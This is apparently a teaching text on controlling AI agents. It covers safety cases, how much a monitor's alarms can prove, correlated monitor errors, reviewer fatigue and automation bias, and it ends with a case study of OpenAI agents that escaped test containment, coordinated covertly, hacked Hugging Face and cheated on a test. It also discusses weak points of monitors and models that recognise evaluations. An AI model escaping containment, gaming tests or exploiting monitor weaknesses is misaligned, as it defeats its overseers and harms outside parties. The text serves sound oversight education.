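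- If a piece of work looks suspicious, the university can ask the agent for it again, to get a harmless version or to see whether the problem recurs.
- A monitor that reads the chain of thought may notice a harmful plan before the agent carries it out.

In an early experiment, Redwood Research compared a few safeguards on programming tasks in which the untrusted model tried to submit code with a hidden weakness. Review by a trusted model stopped this in 62% of test runs. The figure was 79% when a second copy of the untrusted model did the reviewing, and 92% when the trusted model could also edit suspicious code. BlueDot reports these results in its introduction to control and warns that they may not apply to models stronger than the two tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both are now very old, so the experiment is more useful as an example of how to compare safeguards on the same task than for its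 exact rates.

Such a comparison also has to include how much work gets done. The university could prevent all harm from the agent by switching it off, but then nobody would repair the registration system. CSET describes a trade-off between security, the agent's performance and skilled reviewers' time, and using AI models as reviewers adds computing costs.

Suppose the agent produces 100 repairs a week, and the staff have ten hours a week to review them at half an hour each. If a person must approve every repair, the university can install only 20 a week. If a trusted model picks the 20 most suspicious repairs for the staff to review and lets the rest through, the university can install all 100, but this is safe only if any harmful repair would be among those 20.

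Permissions can improve this balance. If 60 of the repairs concern the public timetable, the agent can make them without access to student records. A bad timetable repair could still send people to the wrong room, but it could not leak a transcript. The staff can then spend their ten hours on the other 40 repairs and review half of them instead of a fifth. Someone has to sort the repairs and manage two sets of permissions, but the university loses little of the agent's work.

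Control is therefore easiest when a task needs little access and mistakes can be undone. It is hard when the useful work itself is dangerous. An agent that merges two databases of student records needs to read and change nearly all of them, so narrow permissions would stop it from doing the job. The university might reasonably decide to have a person do that task, or let the agent write the code and have a person run it.

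### A safety case for the university's agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers use safety cases in industries where failures can kill people, and AI developers have only begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

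The simplest safety case is that a system could not do serious harm even if it tried. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind considered this argument appropriate for the models of the time but expected that it might soon stop applying. The university could never make this argument for the maintenance agent, which can read and change student records. It could instead argue that the agent has no harmful aims, but it has no way to show that. The remaining option is a control argument, which is that the agent could do harm but the safeguards would prevent it.

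The case must first define the use it covers, such as repairing the registration system with access to one student record at a time, and then list the outcomes that would be unacceptable. The university might decide that a wrong grade is tolerable if someone corrects it within a day, but that a leak of student records is not. People with the authority to accept the risk should make this decision, though the students whose records are at stake also have an interest in it.

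The university next needs evidence that the safeguards would prevent each unacceptable outcome. For the leak, it would need to show that the agent can't open more records than it should, and that a monitor would detect an attempt to send them out in time for someone to stop it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes separate claims about whether monitors cover every use of the agents, would detect serious misbehaviour, and are themselves trusted. Separating the claims helps because each needs different evidence. The university can check coverage from its own records, but it needs a red team to test detection, and neither check would show that the monitor isn't colluding with the agent.

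If the case relies on the chain of thought, it also has to show that the agent writes its reasoning in a form the monitor can follow, and that the agent could not cause the unacceptable outcome without written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argued that significant technical advances were necessary before anyone could build a robust case of this kind. Given what OpenAI has reported about Astra since then, the university should treat the chain of thought as an additional chance to catch a theft, and make sure its case would hold without it.

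Some of the evidence has to come from the company that supplies the agent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a control argument that includes the claims that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous abilities, and that nobody will steal the model. The university can control who changes the agent's permissions, but it cannot guard the company's servers and may not know when the company has updated the model. It could ask in the contract for notice of each update and the results of the company's tests.

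Finally, the case should state when it stops applying. It covers one agent doing one job with particular safeguards, so it would lapse if the supplier replaced the model, the university gave the agent access to payroll, or the administrator who answers the alarms left and nobody took over. The university would then have to withdraw the agent's access to student records until someone repeated the relevant tests.

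## What can a monitor's alarms prove?

The university's safety case relies on a monitor to detect attempts to steal student records. The university therefore needs to know how much it can conclude from an alarm, or from the absence of one. Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. This statistical problem is much older than AI control, and many of the clearest examples come from medical tests, lie detectors and systems that detect computer break-ins.

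### From counts to Bayes' rule

Suppose the maintenance agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 8 of the 10 harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Every action falls into one of four groups:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,890 | 9,892 |
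| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 108 alarms (7.4%) are real. It is a mistake to confuse this percentage with the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, which is 80%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer from percentages. It divides the share of actions that are both harmful and flagged by the share that the monitor flags for any reason:

P(harmful, given an alarm) = (0.001 × 0.80) / (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.00080 / 0.01079 = 7.4%

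Teachers should probably start with the counts. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* cites a meta-analysis in which only 4% of participants solved problems of this kind. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports that significantly more people succeed with whole numbers. In its breast cancer screening example, 1,030 women test positive and 80 of them (7.8%) have cancer, which is almost the same result as for the monitor.

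### Why the base rate matters so much

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 1 in 1,000. Harmless actions so outnumber harmful ones that even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

The US National Research Council met the same problem when it studied lie detectors for screening government employees. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a statement he gave as chair of the study committee, Fienberg (2002) described an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail about 1,600 people, nearly all of them innocent. If the agency adjusted the test so that about 40 innocent people failed, it would catch only 2 spies. The committee found neither result acceptable.

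The same lie detector can be much more useful in a criminal investigation, where the police already suspect the people they test. In an example from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), someone who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty if half of those tested are guilty, but only a 0.4% chance if 1 in 1,000 is, even though the test is equally accurate in both cases.

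Computer security has even lower base rates. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. If a detector flags 70% of those 20 and only 1 in 100,000 of the others, 58% of its alarms are real. If it flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, only about 2% are real, even if it flags all 20. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful a detector can be.

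The same is true of the university's monitor. If it caught all 10 harmful actions, 9% of its alarms would be real. If it still caught 8 but raised half as many false alarms, 14% would be real.

The university can also raise the base rate by having the monitor check fewer actions. Suppose 9,000 of the actions are timetable repairs, which the agent makes without access to student records. The monitor for record theft then needs to check only the other 1,000. If all 10 harmful actions are among those, it raises 8 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so 45% of its alarms are real. This estimate is a little optimistic, because harmless actions that open student records probably look more suspicious than timetable repairs.

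Most actions are harmless, and if the monitor raises no alarm, the chance of harm falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000. The National Research Council found that security officials widely believed passing a lie detector test cleared a person of suspicion, and warned that acting on this belief could endanger national security. The university would make the same mistake if it stopped keeping logs because the monitor had raised no alarms.

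### Where to set the threshold

A monitor usually gives each action a score for how suspicious it looks, and the university chooses the score at which an alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends partly on how many alarms people can review.

If the staff have time for 50 of the 108 alarms and choose them at random, they can expect to find 3.7 harmful actions (50 × 7.4%). This assumes that they recognise every harmful action they review, which tired or deferential reviewers may not do. Although the monitor flags 80% of harmful actions, each one has only a 37% chance of reaching a reviewer (80% × 50/108).

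Now suppose the university raises the threshold, so that the monitor flags 50% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises about 15 alarms: 5 real and 10 false. A third of the alarms are real, but the monitor misses 5 harmful actions instead of 2. Despite this lower detection rate, the staff find more harmful actions because they can now review every alarm. They find all 5 that the monitor flags, compared with 3.7 at the lower threshold. The lower threshold is better only if they can review at least 68 alarms.

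They could do better still by using the scores to decide what to read first. After reading the 15 most suspicious actions, they would have time for 35 more. The other 93 alarms from the lower threshold include 3 harmful actions, so a random 35 of them should include about one. The staff would then find about 6 harmful actions with the same 50 reviews.

The answer also depends on what the university wants to find out. With the lower threshold and 50 random reviews, it would find fewer than 4 of the 10 harmful actions on average, but it would have an over 99% chance of finding at least one. If the actions are repeated thefts by a misaligned agent, finding one may be enough to get the agent suspended, as Redwood Research's argument requires. But if a single action could send out every student record, the relevant figure is the 37% chance of catching that action.

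Moving to the higher threshold avoids about 90 false alarms but misses 3 more harmful actions, so it is worthwhile only if a missed action is less bad than about 30 false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar calculation for AI overseers that check other systems' work. Giving the overseers a detailed account of how the work was done cut their miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised their false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. For 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the account is worth providing only if a miss is worse than 15 false alarms. If only 1 item in 1,000 were flawed, as in the university's case, a miss would have to be worse than about 15,000 false alarms.

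For the same reason, students should be wary of a monitor's results on a test set. If half of 10,000 test actions are harmful, the university's monitor raises 4,000 real alarms and 50 false ones, so 98.8% of its alarms are real. In the agent's normal work, 7.4% of its alarms are real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting the false alarm rate by how much people can review. If they can review 50 alarms per 10,000 actions, the rate would be about 0.5%.

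Some monitors cannot reach such a rate. Suppose a monitor scores actions from 1 to 10 and gives 2% of the harmless ones a 10. Even if the university sets the highest possible threshold, the monitor still flags that 2%, or about 200 harmless actions a month.

### Good scores, poor alarms

Researchers often summarise a monitor by how well it ranks actions. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful action gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A high AUROC is encouraging, but it averages the monitor's performance over all thresholds, including ones that would produce far too many alarms.

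Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would follow instructions planted in its material. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but when Gao set its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Two other monitors, set for a 10% rate, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20% of cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and considered the test too small to be conclusive. Still, a threshold that produces double the intended false alarm rate on new cases would be a serious problem for anyone with a fixed number of reviewers.

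It also matters whether the university counts false alarms per action or per repair. Gao points out that if a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per check and makes ten independent checks during a harmless task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Similarly, at the university's 1% rate per action, about 39% of harmless repairs would set off an alarm if each took 50 actions. The figure is lower if the false alarms tend to occur together in the same few repairs.

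### Do two monitors help?

Suppose the university adds a second monitor, and each of the two misses 20% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 20% × 20% = 4% of harmful actions. If they miss the same actions, the pair still misses 20%. Real pairs usually fall between these two cases.

The correlation between their errors, ρ, shows where. It is 0 if the errors are independent and, for two monitors with the same miss rate, 1 if they always miss the same actions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula, which for these two monitors becomes:

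Share that both miss = 0.20 × 0.20 + ρ × (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.04 + 0.16ρ

In one study, pairs of AI models judged the same true or false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation between their errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If the errors of the university's monitors were similarly correlated, both monitors would miss 9.8% of harmful actions if they came from the same family, or 8.2% if they came from different families. These rates are about twice what we would expect if the errors were independent.

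Buying the second monitor from another company might help less than the university hopes. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With a second method, mixing families made the results slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from different families.

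Better models may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

For the same reason, adding monitors helps much less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula divides the number of judges by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other judges, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than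 one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel did no better than its best member, to within a fraction of a percentage point. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges of product data were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but that panel did outperform each of its members.

If the university uses two monitors and counts an alarm from either one, fewer harmful actions get through, but there can be up to twice as many false alarms. It could instead have the second monitor recheck only the actions the first one flags. If both have the original 80% and 1% rates and their errors are independent, the second monitor keeps, on average, 6.4 of the 8 real alarms and 1 of the 100 false ones. About 86% of the remaining alarms are then real, but the pair misses 3.6 harmful actions, compared with 2 for the first monitor alone.

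Anthropic uses a two-stage monitor of this kind to approve actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. In figures summarised by gu-log (2026), the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by mistake, and both stages together flagged only 0.4%. But in a separate set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct ones. Adding it makes sense if false alarms would otherwise lead people to switch the monitor off, but not if a single missed action could be disastrous.

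### What a clean test can support

Before installing the monitor, the university might run the agent on 300 harmless tasks. If the monitor raises no alarms, the university can rule out, at 95% confidence, a false alarm rate above about 1% per task, because a monitor with a 1% rate would have only a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of raising none. The test can't rule out a rate just below 1%. If each task were a single action, the monitor from the first example, which raises 100 false alarms a month, would probably also raise no alarms in this test.

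Eypasch (1995) explained a shortcut for this calculation to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If something has not happened in n independent trials, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The exact limit is the rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the shortcut is close enough when n is above 30. Surgeons had published series of keyhole operations with no cases of a particular catastrophic injury, but depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations, or even 12 in 100.

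The same rule applies to missed attacks. If a red team stages 50 thefts and the monitor catches all of them, the miss rate for thefts of that kind could still be as high as 6%. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, the university would need about 3,000 harmless runs without an alarm. For the rate Axelsson wanted, 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000.

The runs also have to be independent. Ten tasks repeated 30 times each provide less evidence than 300 different tasks, because the monitor may respond to each repetition in the same way. Gao calculates that certifying even a 5% false alarm rate takes 59 independent harmless cases. One of Gao's tests had only 23, too few to certify a rate of 10%, so the procedure did not set a threshold. That was the right decision, although reporting zero false alarms would have looked better.

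The upper limit is also not the most likely value. If earlier versions of the monitor had a false alarm rate near 0.2%, that is probably a better guess than 1% after 300 clean runs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for including such knowledge in the estimate in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, and warn that using the upper limit just to be cautious can lead to bad decisions later. For example, the university might hire reviewers for 100 false alarms a month when it should expect 20.

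### When the agent chooses what to try

These calculations assume that future actions will resemble the ones in the test. This is often roughly true of harmless work, but a misaligned agent can choose its harmful actions to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

Suppose a red team stages 50 quick thefts, of which the monitor catches 48, and 50 slow ones, of which it catches 32. The monitor's overall detection rate is 80%, but that figure depends on the equal split between quick and slow thefts. The monitor would catch an agent that always steals slowly only 64% of the time. If the agent can also work out what the 18 slow thefts the monitor missed had in common, the rate could fall close to zero. A larger test with the same mix would estimate the 80% more precisely, but the university would learn more by reporting each kind of theft separately and asking the red team to concentrate on the kind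 the monitor misses most often.

Older detectors had this weakness even without an adaptive opponent. In a large US military evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. False alarms did not rise in the same way, but Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had hardly changed between training and testing. Lie detectors have a similar problem. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) noted that people can learn to imitate some of the physical responses of truthful test takers, and that spies have strong reasons to practise.

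The results for Claude Code's monitor also vary widely with the test. According to gu-log, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for that group could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but even 9% is higher than the rate for the invented attempts. The two tests covered different kinds of harm, so the gap does not only reflect whether the cases were invented or real. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, reports a third test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which the monitor missed 115 (81%) of the 142 agent actions that it should have stopped. None of the cases in these tests required an agent that was trying to evade the monitor.

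A monitor that raises few alarms in real use is also hard to interpret. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' runs over five months, and none of the real ones triggered the most serious level of alert. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests. That is at most 1 run in 10,000, so false alarms at that level must be very rare. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is good evidence that it catches the incidents people notice, but it could still miss incidents that nobody noticed.

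## Why do schemes for controlling AI agents fail?

A control scheme can fail because its designers overlooked something, because the tests behind it were misleading, or because the people who run it don't act as the plan assumes. These causes often combine. Researchers have studied the third cause longest, because air forces, airlines and hospitals had people monitoring machines decades before misaligned agents became a concern.

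### Flaws in the design

The university's list of harms could have a gap even if it covered every permission, because it includes only harms the maintenance agent could cause alone. If the library runs an agent from the same supplier, one agent might give the second agent information that the second has no permission to look up. Neither department would have listed this harm, because each examined only its own agent.

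A monitor may also lack the ability or the context to recognise harm. Suppose the agent opens 200 transcripts in one evening. That is normal the night before the university publishes its results but odd in mid-August. A monitor that checks one action at a time and has no access to the date can't distinguish the two cases.

Missing context can also make a safeguard block the wrong people. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in by AI agents and asked commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's commands. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had to use a freely downloadable model on its own computers instead.

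Finally, safeguards can share a weakness. Two monitors may make the same mistakes, and two safeguards may depend on the same equipment. At the university, an AI monitor checks the agent's log at night and an administrator reads it in the morning. If the log is incomplete, both checks fail.

### Misleading evidence

A red team might spend two weeks attacking a copy of the registration system that has records for 500 invented students. The real system has 30,000 students, decades of old records and staff who make exceptions by hand. During exam week, the monitor will receive many strange but legitimate requests that the test didn't include. If it flags most of them, the staff may make it less sensitive, and the university will then rely on a setting that nobody has tested.

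The agent may also behave differently in a test because it recognises one, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Red teams avoid part of the problem by telling a copy of the agent to attack, but this works only if the copy attacks as well as it can.

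The chain of thought can mislead in a similar way. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that when models used a hint to answer a question, their written reasoning usually didn't mention it. If the maintenance agent writes that it opened a transcript to trace a wrong grade, that may not be what led it to open the transcript. The agent can give a wrong explanation without intending to deceive the administrator, just as people can be sincere but mistaken about the reasons for their own choices.

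### Reviewers who tire

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could keep watch before starting to miss things. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this by having people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face, one step a second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer took a double step, which happened twelve times in each half-hour, or about once in 150 steps. Mackworth reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that people missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate then stayed almost level for the rest of the two-hour session.

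People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of a screening clinic over several months. Cancer was still rare among the cases the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read only those 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%.

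This is a problem for the university, where 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. If a red team tested the administrator on a set in which half the actions were harmful, the result would probably overstate how well she detects harm in her real work. The rarity of harm is also a reason to have a monitor choose which actions she reads, because harmful ones would be more common among them and she would be more likely to stay alert.

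Mackworth's result applies only loosely to people who review an agent's work. His double steps lasted only a moment, while an administrator can take a break and reread a line. But anyone who was looking could recognise a double step, whereas a harmful repair can look harmless even to a fresh reader. The mammogram study is closer, because the radiologists were experts who worked at their own pace and had to use judgement. But a misaligned agent, unlike a tumour, might disguise the harm it does or wait until the reviewer is tired, so the real miss rates could be higher than those in either study.

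Radiologists also have a stronger motive to pay attention, because they know that a missed cancer may kill someone. Transformer expects the people who review AI logs to be "expensive, bored, and mildly resentful software engineers". At the conference Transformer covered, the winners of a role-play outlasted their monitors' patience.

Airports partly remedy this by sometimes adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then telling the screener that it was a test. The university could similarly plant harmless imitations of theft in the agent's logs. Reviewers would then see suspicious actions more often, and the university could measure how many of the imitations they catch in their ordinary work. The imitations would have to be varied and realistic, or reviewers would only learn to recognise imitations.

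### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

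On a few occasions, the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed. Students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. On a few other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. The aid made these students worse at noticing its errors, though an aid that is usually right may still improve results overall.

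Experience makes people less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions, but it does not eliminate the problem. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

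Adding a second person may not help either. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to overlook events that an automated aid failed to announce, and to follow its bad advice. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but they still overlooked unannounced events.

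A steady, mostly reliable machine can make people especially inattentive. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people flew a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept switching between high and low reliability. When monitoring the system was their only job, they caught nearly all of its failures. The lesson for the university might be that administrators shouldn't review the agent while doing other work.

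These cases are fairly similar to AI control, because in each one a person sees a machine's verdict and then decides whether to accept it. But the students could check the verdict against accurate instruments, and the radiologists could check it against the image. The administrator can't read code, so she has nothing to check the monitor against. Even if she is determined not to defer to it, her approval adds little protection.

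A programmer could check the monitor's verdict, ideally by judging each repair before seeing that verdict. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, though, and it takes more time. The programmer would also still be reading code and comments written by the agent. If the agent is misaligned, it has an interest in seeming harmless, unlike the flight simulator's aid, which made mistakes but wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

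Reviewers may also grow fond of the agent. At the conference, *Transformer*'s reporter suggested to several people that researchers who talk to a model for dozens of hours a week might become less likely to treat ambiguous signs as a threat. They generally agreed. The evidence for this risk is only conversation, but an easy safeguard would be to have people who don't work with the agent every day do some of the reviewing.

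### Alarms nobody acts on

Patients in intensive care are attached to monitors that set off an alarm when a reading, such as the heart rate, goes outside a set range. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm recorded in five intensive care units at one hospital over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only on a screen, but about 380,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them to be false.

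Alarm fatigue means that people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, because so many need no action. For *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) filmed 551 hours of care. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms required action. Nurses typically took about 10 minutes to respond, and they slowed over a shift, from 6 minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth.

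The nurses did still respond to alarms, typically in just over a minute when one signalled a life-threatening heart rhythm. Nurses with at least a year's experience took about twice as long as newer ones, which could mean that experience had dulled their response or that it had taught them which alarms could wait. The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no clear difference to response times, although a smaller study by the same group had found that it did. So the evidence that the vast majority of alarms are needless is stronger than the evidence about how they change nurses' behaviour.

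The finding about life-threatening alarms is probably the most useful one for the university. Staff can stay responsive to a few alarms they know are serious, even when they receive many that aren't. The university could reserve night-time phone calls for signs that records are leaving its systems, and put everything else in a list for the morning.

Hospitals also have a harder problem than the university. A nurse has to go to the patient, because a child's illness can't be paused while someone decides whether an alarm is real. The university can pause the agent automatically and lose only a few hours of repairs if the alarm is false. It should do this wherever a pause is harmless, since an agent can do a lot of damage in 10 minutes. The university is worse off in one respect, because an administrator may need an hour to find out whether an alarm was false, while a nurse can see at a glance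 that a child is sitting up and playing.

### Safeguards that slow work

People often bypass a safeguard because it gets in the way of their job. In many hospitals, nurses must scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine before giving a dose. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround at five hospitals and 31 causes, including unreadable barcodes, flat batteries and emergencies. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for about 10% of the medicines they recorded.

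The nurses had patients waiting for medicine and a scanner that didn't work, so blaming carelessness would miss most of the causes. The same thing could easily happen at the university. If the monitor holds each repair for an hour, staff will want an exemption for urgent ones, and over time they will call more repairs urgent. The university's safety case would still describe a monitor that checks every repair, even though the exempt ones skip it.

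This evidence should apply well to AI, because it depends on pressure at work and hardly at all on the technology. Unlike hospitals, AI developers are also tempted to leave safeguards off during internal tests because no customer is using the model, even though those tests may involve their most capable models.

### The Hugging Face incident

The Virginia AI Security Initiative, a student group at the University of Virginia, invited students to a discussion in September 2026 about the break-in at Hugging Face. According to its notice, OpenAI's agents had escaped internal environments, coordinated swarms of more than 700 agents and hacked outside companies.

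The notice is broadly right. The figure comes from an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They identified 1,200 agents that had communicated without authorisation, 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. "Companies" is a little loose, because OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first statement that Hugging Face was the only outside company where it had found a break-in of that severity. Elsewhere, the agents had got into individual accounts, including four during this incident.

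The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set, and were trying to get credit for tasks that may have been impossible. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, objects to the word "rogue" because the agent did what it was asked to do, but cheated. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, which is also fair, because nobody at the company wanted the agents to pursue a good score this way. The attack did not improve their scores.

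Both companies have published accounts of who noticed what, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds some details from OpenAI's full technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for others, and agents using the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the outage in July |
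| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about agents | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team repaired the damaged service, and testing resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
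| 19 July | Another alarm sounded at OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests and investigate |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI therefore began stopping the tests eight days after the break-in started, 22 days after the June alarm and almost eight weeks after the first observation in May. Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents were attacking it, found and contained the attack within days. It did so with an AI system that sorts security alerts, so the incident is also an example of automated monitoring that worked.

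The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *Axios*. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets it hosts, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI's first statement made the company look better than the full timeline does. On 21 July it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That refers to the alarm on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and published a notice about it. The Decoder, citing a Reuters timeline, also reported that the two companies didn't communicate until around 20 July. This fits OpenAI's account only if its routine enquiry on 17 July doesn't count as communication. Students studying an incident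 like this should read the later reports as well as the first announcement.

The staff investigated the alarm and traced it to the agents, but decided on 27 June that the test didn't need to stop. That was a failure of judgement or procedure rather than alarm fatigue, so fewer false alarms might not have prevented it. The repair in July was also limited, because the security team dealt with the outage and the weaknesses it had found without knowing how much the agents were communicating or what this meant for keeping them contained.

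Several safeguards were also missing. OpenAI had switched some off on purpose to measure the most that its models could do in a cyberattack. That is a good reason to remove a safeguard that makes a model refuse, but not to stop watching the model, since a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning doesn't make the agent less capable. Yet OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which covered much of its other work, did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

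Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Helen Toner of CSET blamed haste, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI companies were "moving so fast that they are not taking the time to do things well". Toner is not a neutral observer, since she left OpenAI's board in 2023 after supporting the removal of its chief executive. OpenAI has not said that haste was why the monitors weren't running. Her explanation is still plausible, given how much the company's later precautions have slowed its research.

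The incident also involved weak evidence and a gap in the design. OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain the agents, but they escaped through weaknesses nobody had known about. The designers had intended most of the agents to work separately, but the agents found ways to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some agents declined to join the attack because they considered it unethical, and the others continued without them.

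OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents. Its tests after the incident suggest that the current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident, so the tests may overstate how well the monitor would have done at the time. An alert also might not have stopped the agents, since staff received one about them on 27 June and let the test continue.

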